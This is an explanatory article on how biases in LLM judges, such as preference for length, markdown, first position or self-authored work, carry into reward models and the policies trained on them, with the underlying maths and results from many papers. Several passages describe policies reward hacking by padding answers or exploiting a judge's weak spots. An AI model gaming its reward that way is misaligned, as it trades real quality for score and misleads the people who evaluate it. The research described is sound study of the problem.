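# How grading biases pass from judges into reward models and the models trained on them

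## What are a judge and a reward model, and in what sense is one a frozen copy of the other?

Large language models acquire most of their abilities by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers add a stage of training in which people or other language models judge a model's answers, and the training makes the better-judged kind of answer more likely. Developers also use such judgements to grade and rank finished models, so a flaw in the judging can distort both training and evaluation. For example, a judge with verbosity bias, also called length bias, prefers the longer response even when the extra length adds nothing. Such a judge overrates wordy models, and if the same bias enters the training signal, it can make the next model wordier.

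In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the model being trained is called the *policy*. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. A *judge* is a person, or a language model with written instructions, that compares or scores responses. A *reward model* is a separate model that developers train on judgements to give each response a number, the reward. The policy is then trained to produce responses with higher rewards. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward models as proxies for what a task's designer wants, since designers often have only a loose description of the goal and need a number.

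### One prompt and two answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" to illustrate biases in judging. The paper's short answer, A, has ten words: "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." Its padded answer, B, covers the same three benefits in 41 words, with "muscular fortification through resistance training" in place of "strengthens muscles". B also adds a few details, such as thirty minutes of activity a day, which is part of why padding can be hard to tell from substance.

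A judge reads both and picks B. The prompt, the two answers and the label "B" together make one *preference pair*. A model learns very little from a single pair, so developers collect them in bulk. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so any method that learns from such labels has to allow for noise.

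The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the odds of one response beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. If r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) points out that only the difference between rewards matters, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. A reward of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another reward.

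To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number in place of a next word. They then adjust the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is large when the reward model gives the judge's choice a low probability. Suppose the judge chose B, but an untrained reward model gives A a reward of 1.0 and B a reward of 0.4. It puts the chance of the label "B" at 35%, and the loss is 1.04. Training raises B's reward and lowers A's. Once B leads by 2, the loss has fallen to 0.13 and this pair produces only small updates, because their size is proportional to the probability that the reward model still gives to the label "A".

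In the last step, the reward model takes the judge's place. The policy writes answers to a new prompt, say about the benefits of sleep, and the reward model scores each one. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. If the judge's labels on exercise and thousands of other prompts tended to favour padded answers, a padded answer about sleep will probably score well too, even though no judge has read it or compared two answers on that subject.

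*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses labels from people. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divides it into two stages, fitting a reward model to preference pairs and then maximising that model's output with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) follows the same procedure but uses labels from a language model. The name comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a model reads a prompt, two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that is better and closer to the principle. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias.

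Without a constraint, reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward whatever responses earn the highest reward. Developers therefore subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's. This keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. *Controllable AI* (2026) observes that the penalty limits drift but does not correct a faulty reward.

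*Best-of-N* uses a reward model without training the policy. It draws N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) treats the result as a mildly optimised policy and gives its KL divergence from the original model as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. A larger N, or a smaller β in reinforcement learning, means more *optimisation pressure*, which is a stronger push towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

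### Three ways of asking

So far the judge has chosen between two answers, but it can grade in other ways. The protocols in the table differ in what the judge sees and what it returns.

| Protocol | What the judge sees | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Prompt and two responses | "Which answer is better, A or B?" | B |
| Pointwise | Prompt and one response | "Rate answer B from 1 to 7 for overall quality." | 6 |
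| Rubric | Prompt, one response and a list of criteria | "Does answer B name a benefit for the heart (weight 3)? Does it use plain words (weight 2)?" | Yes, no: 3 points of 5 |

A well-known pairwise prompt for model judges, which Lambert reprints, comes from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. It lists depth and level of detail among the qualities to consider, and a few lines later it instructs the judge to ignore length. These instructions conflict for a pair like A and B, and the label does not record why the winning answer won. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that pairwise labels combine every criterion into one comparison, so nobody can tell from the label which parts of a response were right or wrong.

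Pointwise scales often come with descriptions of some of the grades. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, for instance, a summary earns a 4 for coverage if it leaves out at least one important piece of information that a reader needs. That paper prints the scale under the heading "Rubric". In more recent work a *rubric* usually means a list of separate criteria, often with weights, and the judge gives a verdict on each. The judge that decides during training whether a response meets each criterion, or whether it matches a reference answer, is the *verifier*. In the simplest version the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

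r(x, y) = Σ wⱼvⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where x is the prompt, y the response, wⱼ the weight of criterion j, and vⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not. Real rubrics can be longer and less tidy. One template for science questions in Lambert asks for seven to twenty items, with weights from 1 to 5 and negative weights for common mistakes.

Comparing two scores gives a preference, but a pairwise judge assigns no value to a response on its own, as *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) notes. In that paper's method, the rubric depends only on the prompt, and each verdict depends only on the prompt, the response and the rubric. A response therefore gets the same reward whichever other response, if any, appears beside it, and the order of presentation cannot matter. A numerical score is nearly essential for reinforcement learning, and *RewardVerse* (2026), which deals with judging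 video, rules out using its pairwise protocol as a reward because it doesn't produce one.

### One model, two readings

Bharadwaj and colleagues use the term *preference model* for anything that stands in for human preferences, and they write its two uses as functions. The first scores one response to a query with a real number, W(Q, R) → s, which is the reward in training. The second compares two responses to a query and returns 1 if it prefers the first and 0 otherwise, W(Q, R₁, R₂) → {0, 1}. In evaluation, the share of 1s over many queries is one model's win rate against another. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) draws the same parallel between reward models and automatic evaluation metrics. Both measure the quality of generated text, and people use reward models to improve a model and metrics to monitor it.

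The Bradley-Terry formula connects scoring answers with choosing between them. A scorer can choose between two answers by picking the one with the higher score, but a judge's choices can't always be turned back into scores. A judge may pick whichever answer comes first, or may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Giving each answer a single score can't reproduce either pattern. A reward model trained on such labels smooths over the inconsistencies and ends up with a consistent scale that the judge never had.

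### What is frozen, and what is a copy

A reward model copies a judge only in the sense that it is trained to reproduce the judge's choices on the pairs in the dataset. The dataset doesn't record the reasons for those choices. B may have won because it mentioned thirty minutes a day, or because it looked more thorough at a glance, but the label is "B" either way. Where several judges disagreed, the reward model learns something like the balance of their votes.

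The copy is frozen in two respects. The labels record what particular judges preferred, at a particular time, among responses from particular models, and the reward model's weights stay fixed while the policy trained against it changes. Suppose the judges compared answers of ten to forty words. After many updates, the policy may write four hundred words on the benefits of exercise, though the judges never compared answers like that. A person reading it might lose patience halfway through, but the reward model can only extend whatever trend it found among the shorter answers.

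Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this an exact form. Write π₁ for the starting model, which produced the responses in the preference pairs, and πᵢ for the policy at a later step i. With unlimited pairs from π₁, training finds the parameters θ° that fit preferences best on π₁'s responses. The parameters that fit best on πᵢ's responses, θ*, are in general different ones. If Lᵢ is the average loss on pairs of πᵢ's responses, then

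Lᵢ(θ°) ≥ Lᵢ(θ*).

The two sides are guaranteed to be equal when the policy has not yet changed, which is typically true only at the first update. More labels on old responses do not close the gap. This argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. If it could, enough data would make it accurate on both old and new responses. The assumption seems safe because the reward model has to reduce everything people want from an answer to a single number.

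People's preferences also change, so a learned reward can go out of date even if the policy stays the same. *Controllable AI* lists staleness and exploitation as the two ways a learned reward fails.

Freezing the reward model is a design choice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already describes a variant that keeps collecting human choices on new samples and periodically retrains the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* allows for the same loop, though most of its comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. More recent methods routinely update the evaluator alongside the policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that the two can then adapt to each other and settle on shared shortcuts unless something outside the loop constrains them. Even these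 methods tend to keep some part fixed. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) rewrites the rubrics as the policy improves, but uses a frozen judge to train the model that writes them.

### Training without a separate reward model

Calling a reward model a frozen copy of a judge is most accurate when developers collect labels and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them. It is less accurate for two other common arrangements.

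A prompted language model can give the rewards directly. During training, it scores each new response using a scale or rubric, and the policy is trained on that score. There is no intermediate dataset of labels, so nothing copies anyone's verdicts. The judge's own biases, which come from its earlier training and the wording of its instructions, reach the policy directly. The judge is still frozen in the sense that its weights do not change during the run. Some systems fall between the two types. The generative reward models in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) are language models trained further on preference labels, and they give their verdict as text, "A" or "B".

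*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) lets the labels train the policy itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Its starting point is a mathematical fact about training with a KL penalty. For any reward r, the best possible policy gives each response its probability under the starting model π₀, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the next step, which is to solve that relation for the reward:

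r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The rescaling term Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and the loss becomes

L = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] ).

This is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by the difference between the policy's log-probability for an answer and the starting model's. A label "B" on the exercise pair now trains the policy directly, making the padded answer more probable relative to the short one than it was under the starting model.

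How much of this is frozen depends on where the pairs come from. Raychev and colleagues explain that offline DPO reuses a fixed set of preference pairs, whose responses may come from other models. Online DPO keeps drawing new pairs from the current policy and has a judge label them. The labels therefore apply to the policy's current responses, but the judge usually stays the same throughout the run.

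## Why is the same instrument used both to grade and to train?

Researchers in machine translation and summarisation trained models on evaluation scores years before anyone trained chatbots on preference labels. A text generator learned to predict the next word of a reference text from the correct words before it, but in use it had to continue from its own words, mistakes included. Gehrmann's position paper credits a 2016 paper by Ranzato and colleagues with naming this mismatch *exposure bias*. Researchers also graded the whole output with a different measure from the one used in training, so if that grade was what mattered, it made sense to train on it.

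### From word overlap to labels written by models

Overlap metrics were the first grades used as rewards. BLEU, a translation metric, counts the short word sequences that a system's output shares with a human translation, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. Ordinary gradient methods cannot learn directly from such a count, so researchers used reinforcement learning with the metric as the reward. By 2018 they had done this for translation, captioning and summarisation.

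Researchers had also encountered reward hacking, as some models learned to write broken sentences full of the right words. According to Gehrmann, metrics that compared meaning rather than wording greatly reduced the problem. Researchers also made a routine of validating a new metric and then trying it as a reward. BLEURT, for instance, appeared in 2020, went through that year's competition for translation metrics, and was tried as a reward model in 2021.

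Human preference models grew out of separate work on games and robotics, which began in 2017 and expanded to summarisation in 2020. Gehrmann observes that the 2020 summarisation paper compared its human preferences with ROUGE but not with existing learned metrics.

The next step was to replace human labellers with models. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a model labelled answers for harmlessness, while people still labelled them for helpfulness. The model's label was a probability, based on how likely it was to answer "A" or "B". Lee and colleagues at Google then tested RLAIF on summarisation and dialogue. They had the labelling model read each pair in both orders and averaged the results. UltraFeedback (Cui and colleagues, 2023) turned the approach into a public dataset, in which GPT-4 graded four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty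 and helpfulness. In the same year, MT-Bench popularised GPT-4 as a judge of finished chatbots, so one model was both writing training labels and grading the results.

### What laboratories do now

Those methods are now outdated, although researchers still use UltraFeedback as data. Model reports from 2025 and 2026 describe a mixture of rewards. Developers tend to use a program when one can check the answer. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, lists several such rewards for image tasks. One is the overlap between the region the model marks and the correct region, and another is based on the number of character edits between the model's transcription and the true text. Both are standard evaluation metrics, so Moonshot still trains on metrics for these tasks, as earlier developers did. For open-ended requests, it used generative reward models that grade such things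 as helpfulness, level of detail and the look of finished documents. It wrote several alternative rubrics to make reward hacking harder.

Moonshot had its earlier model, Kimi K2, rank its own answers by comparing them in pairs. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), training kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, on the theory that better judgement there would carry over to tasks such as creative writing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes combining answering and judging more closely. DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number, with the policy itself. The policy grades answers to hard-to-verify tasks, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains its judging along with its answering.

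NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a separate judge, a large Qwen3 model with extra training, which reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models because each has faults. Rules are precise but cover only what can be written as a rule, while generative reward models are harder to exploit but give noisier scores.

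All of these developers release their models' weights. The leading closed developers publish less about their rewards, though Gehrmann notes that Google, in its Gemini 2.5 report, names rubric-based scoring by prompted models as an important ingredient. For open-ended tasks, then, the reward now often comes from a language model that grades answers against written criteria. Automatic evaluation of finished chatbots usually works the same way.

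### Why developers share it

Grading and training both require an estimate of how good a suitable reader would find an answer. A developer who has a decent way to make that estimate for one purpose has little reason to build another from scratch.

Many requests also have no simpler substitute for a judge. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but no answer key covers the health benefits of exercise. A good answer would score lower on an overlap metric just because its wording differed from the reference.

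People can judge such answers, but not as fast as training requires. In an experiment for *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a benchmark for reward models and judges, Frick, Li and colleagues had nine reward models each choose among sixteen answers to each of 8,000 prompts, which took more than a million scores. They then used DPO to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each reward model's choices, and asked the public to compare the resulting models. The public cast 12,190 votes, about one for every 95 automatic scores.

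Even automatic judgements take enough compute to affect how the method is designed. Comparing every pair among sixteen answers takes 120 judgements. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a scheme in which the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of answers, while *Nemotron-Cascade 2* goes back to comparing every pair to get a better signal. DeepSeek presents its design partly as a way to need very few human annotations.

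Developers also want to train models for what others will measure. Moonshot trained a judge for Kimi K2 that flags factual claims unsupported by the given context, and used it as a reward. The idea came from the evaluation framework of FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of faithfulness to sources. Moonshot also tested the finished model on FACTS Grounding, among other benchmarks. NVIDIA's training data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* include some human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by such votes. This practice is legitimate. If the benchmark measures faithfulness well, a model that learns from a similar judge should become more faithful, although the judge and the benchmark may miss the same errors.

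### One kind of object, two research fields

Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of tool. Both are designed to agree with expert human raters, and they share faults, such as scoring text higher for its length or confident tone. Gehrmann complains that researchers who study one rarely read work on the other.

To measure how often research on metrics and research on reward models cite each other, Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers a year on each subject from 2021 to 2025 and searched the titles and abstracts of the works they cited for words such as "metric", or "reward" and "policy". Fewer than 10% of citations crossed between the fields, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to work in the same field. The exact shares deserve little weight because keywords are a crude test, and a paper can introduce a metric without using the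 word. But the venues cited also suggest that the fields are separate, since reward-model papers cite mostly machine-learning conferences, while papers on metrics spread their citations more evenly.

Gehrmann also ran two small experiments to see what is lost through the separation. One used the harder translation questions in a multilingual benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, was right on 86% of English-to-Chinese pairs, against 80% for GPT-4o and 79% for Aya Expanse 32B. From English to German it scored 68%, close to Aya's 69% and ahead of GPT-4o's 61%. On translations into English it scored 59% from both Chinese and German, well below GPT-4o's 77% and 71%. The metric's results were mixed, but the benchmark's creators had not tried any translation metric before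 concluding that hard translations called for more sophisticated methods.

The other experiment tested general-purpose judges on a metrics benchmark. Gehrmann gave several language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the instructions that human raters had followed in SEAHORSE, a large collection of judgements on summaries. The models judged whether each of 7,793 summaries was attributable to its source article. Their verdicts correlated with the human ones at between 0.42 and 0.50, while a dedicated metric, which had the advantage of training on the same kind of data, reached 0.59. The two reasoning models gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, and this comparison may be more useful than the correlations. Two judges can evidently agree because they respond to the same features of a text, whether or not people respond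 to those features too.

Gehrmann advises the fields to share data, methods and ways of testing evaluators, but not to merge. The reason is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a few measures served every purpose, developers would optimise for those, and models' scores could rise without the models improving. The advice is hard to follow in current practice because a capable general model is the convenient choice for both grading and training.

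### How a bias can spare a ranking and mislead training

Some errors do little damage in an evaluation but a lot in training, and verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, can be one of them. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that listen to two spoken answers and decide which is better. When people had rated two answers as tied and one answer's transcript was at least five tokens (words or pieces of words) longer, every judge tended to prefer the longer answer. Yet one of the judges, GPT-4o-Audio, ranked the competing systems almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

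Manakul and colleagues give two reasons why the bias left the relative order of the systems intact. It mainly decides close calls, and ties made up only about 20% of the data. It also favoured no particular system. Another judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, reached only 0.81 on the same task, so judges don't always rank systems well, though length may not be the cause.

A judge's bias can cancel out when it affects two chatbots equally. Suppose a judge scores each answer by its true quality plus half a point for every 100 words. Two chatbots' answers both average 200 words, with average quality 6.0 and 6.4. The judge gives them 7.0 and 7.4. Both scores are a point too high, but the order and the gap are correct. The judge would rank the chatbots wrongly only if the weaker one's answers averaged more than 80 words longer than the stronger one's, because 80 words add 0.4 points.

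Suppose a developer trains the better chatbot on this judge's scores. For one prompt, the chatbot writes an answer of quality 6.5 in 150 words and another of quality 6.3 in 250 words. The judge gives them 7.25 and 7.55, so training makes the worse answer more likely. Training compares one model's answers to the same prompt, which will often be close in quality, so close calls, a minority in the ranking, may be the normal case in training. Manakul and colleagues found a similar pattern for position bias, which grew as the difference in quality between two recordings shrank.

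Training produces a system that the bias favours, even if the bias favoured none at the outset, because an optimiser searches for whatever the score rewards. An evaluation only scores the answers it is given. If the chatbot in the example ends up writing 400-word answers of quality 6.0, the judge gives them 8.0. The chatbot then outranks its earlier version, which scored 7.4 but wrote better answers.

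Frick and colleagues' results show the same split in real reward models. They compared each reward model's choices with human votes on pairs of answers, and its ranking of chatbots with the human ranking. The table gives both results for harder prompts, along with the score that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct earned from human voters after training on the reward model's choices. It scored 1178 before that training.

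| Reward model | Pairs judged as people did | Rank correlation | Voters' score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Length-only baseline | 59.8% | 0.34 | not used |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |

The Skywork model judged the fewest pairs correctly but ranked the chatbots almost perfectly, presumably because its errors were spread across systems and averaged out. The errors did not average out in training, and the policy was no better afterward. InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked the chatbots much less accurately but provided better training labels. Across the nine reward models, rank correlation had almost no relation to the scores voters gave the policies after training, and accuracy on pairs of human preferences predicted those scores best.

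The length-only baseline also shows that agreement with people doesn't guarantee accuracy. It agreed with people on nearly 60% of pairs, more than the Skywork model did. But on questions with verifiable answers, it picked the correct response over an incorrect one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

### Why accuracy on pairs does not settle it

Frick and colleagues trained with DPO, which uses only the reward model's choice of a better and a worse answer. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the rewards are. If a reward model gives two likely answers 2.00 and 2.01, it has ranked them, but the policy can learn almost nothing from a gap that small.

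Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, made this precise. They measured the separation between likely answers by the *reward variance*,

V = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²],

where y and y′ are independent responses from the policy to the same prompt, r is the reward, and E denotes the average. They proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), other things being equal. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the one used in training. Accuracy does not appear in it, since accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards.

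To test the theory, Razin and colleagues let one large reward model stand in for true human preferences and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against several other reward models. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that their variances could be compared. One model ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of only 0.11, because it gave nearly the same reward to all the answers the policy was likely to produce. An ordinary reward model had a variance of 0.63 and ranked only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. The perfectly accurate model improved the policy's true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training with a less accurate reward model raised the true reward more than training with the true reward did.

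Accuracy still matters. The perfectly accurate model was an artificial case, and Razin and colleagues caution that the relation between accuracy and improvement depends on which reward models are compared. After one epoch, a combination of variance and accuracy predicted the gain in true reward better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training, the policies that learned from imperfect rewards stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse.

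High variance in reward can also come from a reward model's errors rather than from real differences in quality. In a second experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B separated the policies' answers most strongly and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise to match. Verbosity bias could plausibly have this effect, since answers to the same prompt usually differ in length and the bias would give longer ones more reward.

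The right test of a reward model therefore depends on how the model will be used. In best-of-N, where only the top answer matters, Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. In reinforcement learning, the best reward model also depends on the policy, because rewards that separate one policy's likely answers may barely distinguish another's. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories of prompt predicted the trained policy's success better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because training exploits any weak area.

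The length of training also matters. Raychev and colleagues trained policies against successive versions of one generative judge and found that the most accurate version is not necessarily the best reward. They also compared a judge they had trained on preference labels with an off-the-shelf one, with both reasoning before giving a verdict. The policy trained with the first judge reached the higher peak, a rating of 803 on their measure of quality, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, below the other policy's 542.

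## How does the way of asking shape the bias in the labels?

Longer answers often win because they contain more of what the reader wanted, so a preference for them in ordinary data isn't enough to show verbosity bias. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) points out that in the judgements published with MT-Bench, answer length correlates strongly with win rate for both GPT-4 and the human annotators. GPT-4 and the annotators may have liked padding, or the stronger chatbots may have written longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues) addresses this by splitting win rate into the amount of information, which depends on length, and desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness that are independent of length.

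### Tests that change one feature

The cleanest way to measure a bias is to give the judge two versions of an answer that differ in only one feature. An unbiased judge should call a tie or, if it has to choose, pick each version about equally often.

| Bias | What the researcher changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Adds filler or repetition | The information in the answer |
| Formatting | Turns prose into headings, lists and bold text | The content |
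| Confident tone | Makes the wording firmer | The claims, including any mistakes |
| Position | Swaps the order of the two answers | Both answers |
| Sycophancy | Adds flattery or deference | The substance of the answer |
| Self-preference | Changes who the judge thinks wrote the answer | The answer |

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran early versions of two of these tests in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. To test for verbosity bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its own list. A judge failed if it rated the padded version as better. All the judges were vulnerable, but GPT-4 failed much less often than GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. The same judges always called a tie between two identical answers, so that easier test would have missed the problem. To test for position bias, they ran GPT-3.5 twice on each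 question to get two similar answers, and found that most judges favoured whichever came first.

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 preferred longer answers more than people did, and proposed a metric for the bias. Testing with the tied pairs that Manakul and colleagues used takes less work, since nobody has to rewrite an answer, but two tied answers may differ in more than length.

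### Padding and formatting

More recent judges don't all lean the same way. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges from four companies between April and June 2025, using pairwise comparisons. The verbosity test had 50 questions, each with a base answer averaging 64 words and an expanded one averaging 178. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, which were meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The bias score is

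b = P(judge picks the longer answer) − P(judge picks the shorter answer).

The length score runs from −1 to 1, and ties count towards neither side. The formatting score works the same way, with a markdown answer (one with headings, bullet points and bold text) in place of the longer answer and a plain prose answer in place of the shorter one.

| Judge | Longer answer | Longer answer, judge reasons step by step | Markdown |
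|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.68 |

The first slot was supposed to hold the expanded answer, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the expansion was shorter than the original. Counting wins for the first slot as wins for length would have scored those pairs backwards, so Soumik counted tokens to determine whether each verdict favored the longer answer. This correction changed the conclusion, but the paper's list of main claims still includes a line, apparently left over from the earlier scoring, that all five judges prefer the shorter answer.

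In another 25 pairs, the judges compared a full answer of about 485 words with roughly the first 40% of the same answer. Every judge preferred the full answer at least 88% of the time. Claude still chose the longer answer when the extra length was useful, so its mild preference for the shorter answer in the main test was a reaction to filler.

Developers need to test the direction of each judge's length bias, because a length penalty that suits Llama's labels would make the bias in Claude's worse. They also need to test with the prompt they intend to use, since asking for step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o from neutral to a clear preference for longer answers and reversed the direction of Claude's preference. The small values should be read with caution, as Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of fifty, against 22 for Llama. All five models are also more than a year old, so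 the figures are a poor guide to any judge in use now.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning had the opposite effect. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues took questions with verifiable answers and had another model pad the answer that should lose. A small judge, Qwen3-4B, gave consistent verdicts in 83% of cases when it reasoned first and 74% when it didn't. The results probably differ because one answer here was worse for a reason that a judge could find by reading carefully. Soumik's pairs had no such difference, and a judge that looks hard for one may credit the extra detail.

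Formatting produced larger biases than length for every judge except Llama, where the two were about equal. Soumik showed the markdown and prose versions in both orders, so position can't explain the result. Two human annotators judged 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time. GPT-4o chose it in 53% of the same pairs, and the other four judges in 73% to 97%. The human figure is rough, since one annotator was the author and the two agreed on only about half the pairs. Some of the judges' preference for markdown may be reasonable, because it was strongest for technical and factual questions, where headings and lists can help a reader, and weakest for creative writing.

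### Position and authorship

Soumik also tested position bias by putting the same answer in both slots and found almost none, at most 0.04. But the judges of 2023 already passed that test. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) used different answers and had four judges compare 12 chatbots with a fixed opponent on 24 prompts, in both orders. A chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. This advantage varied a good deal between chatbots and reached 25 points for one.

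Position bias also depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare closely matched answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. With GPT-4o-mini, the first answer won most of the comparisons on 21 questions. With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

Position bias mostly adds noise to the labels if developers randomise the order of the answers when they collect preference pairs. But if they always put one model's answers first, they get labels biased towards that model's style, whatever it is.

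Scoring answers one at a time removes the bias from the order of a pair, but the order of the grades on the scale can still bias the judge. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, observe that picking a grade from a written scale is a multiple-choice question. They showed six judges a five-point scale with the grades listed in ten different orders, so that each grade appeared equally often in each place. Without a position bias, a judge would choose each place 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31% of the time and the first only 12%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place 28% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Changing only the order of the grades changed which answer came top on 15% to 41% of prompts. When judges scored several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also shifted the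 scores.

Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that rates its own answers highly may simply write good ones. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for it without using written answers. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked 20 story constraints from a pool of 200, thirty times over. The same models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 without being told which model had picked them. Because the models wrote no new text, writing style couldn't reveal which model had picked a set.

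Seven of the ten models rated their own sets higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the widest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its sets highly. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. The remaining self-preference averaged 0.003 points.

In a second experiment, the judges saw sets described as "your own selection" or as coming from another language model, and half of these labels were false. The judges scored sets labelled as their own 0.43 points higher than sets labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. A follow-up with research proposals found a smaller effect, about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It therefore makes sense to hide authorship from judges, though this may not be enough for ordinary prose, where a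 judge could still recognise its own style.

### Two answers side by side, or one at a time

The protocol can matter more than the judge. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, gave the same judges the same answers under both protocols. The judges were a small and a large model from each of two families, Llama and Qwen2.5. Tripathi and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to add one of three *distractor features*, which are appealing but irrelevant to the question the judge has to settle:

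- *Assertiveness* meant confident, authoritative phrasing.
- *Prolixity* meant wordier, denser language with an academic vocabulary.
- *Sycophancy* meant an exceptionally polite and supportive tone. This covers flattery more than agreement with a user's false belief.

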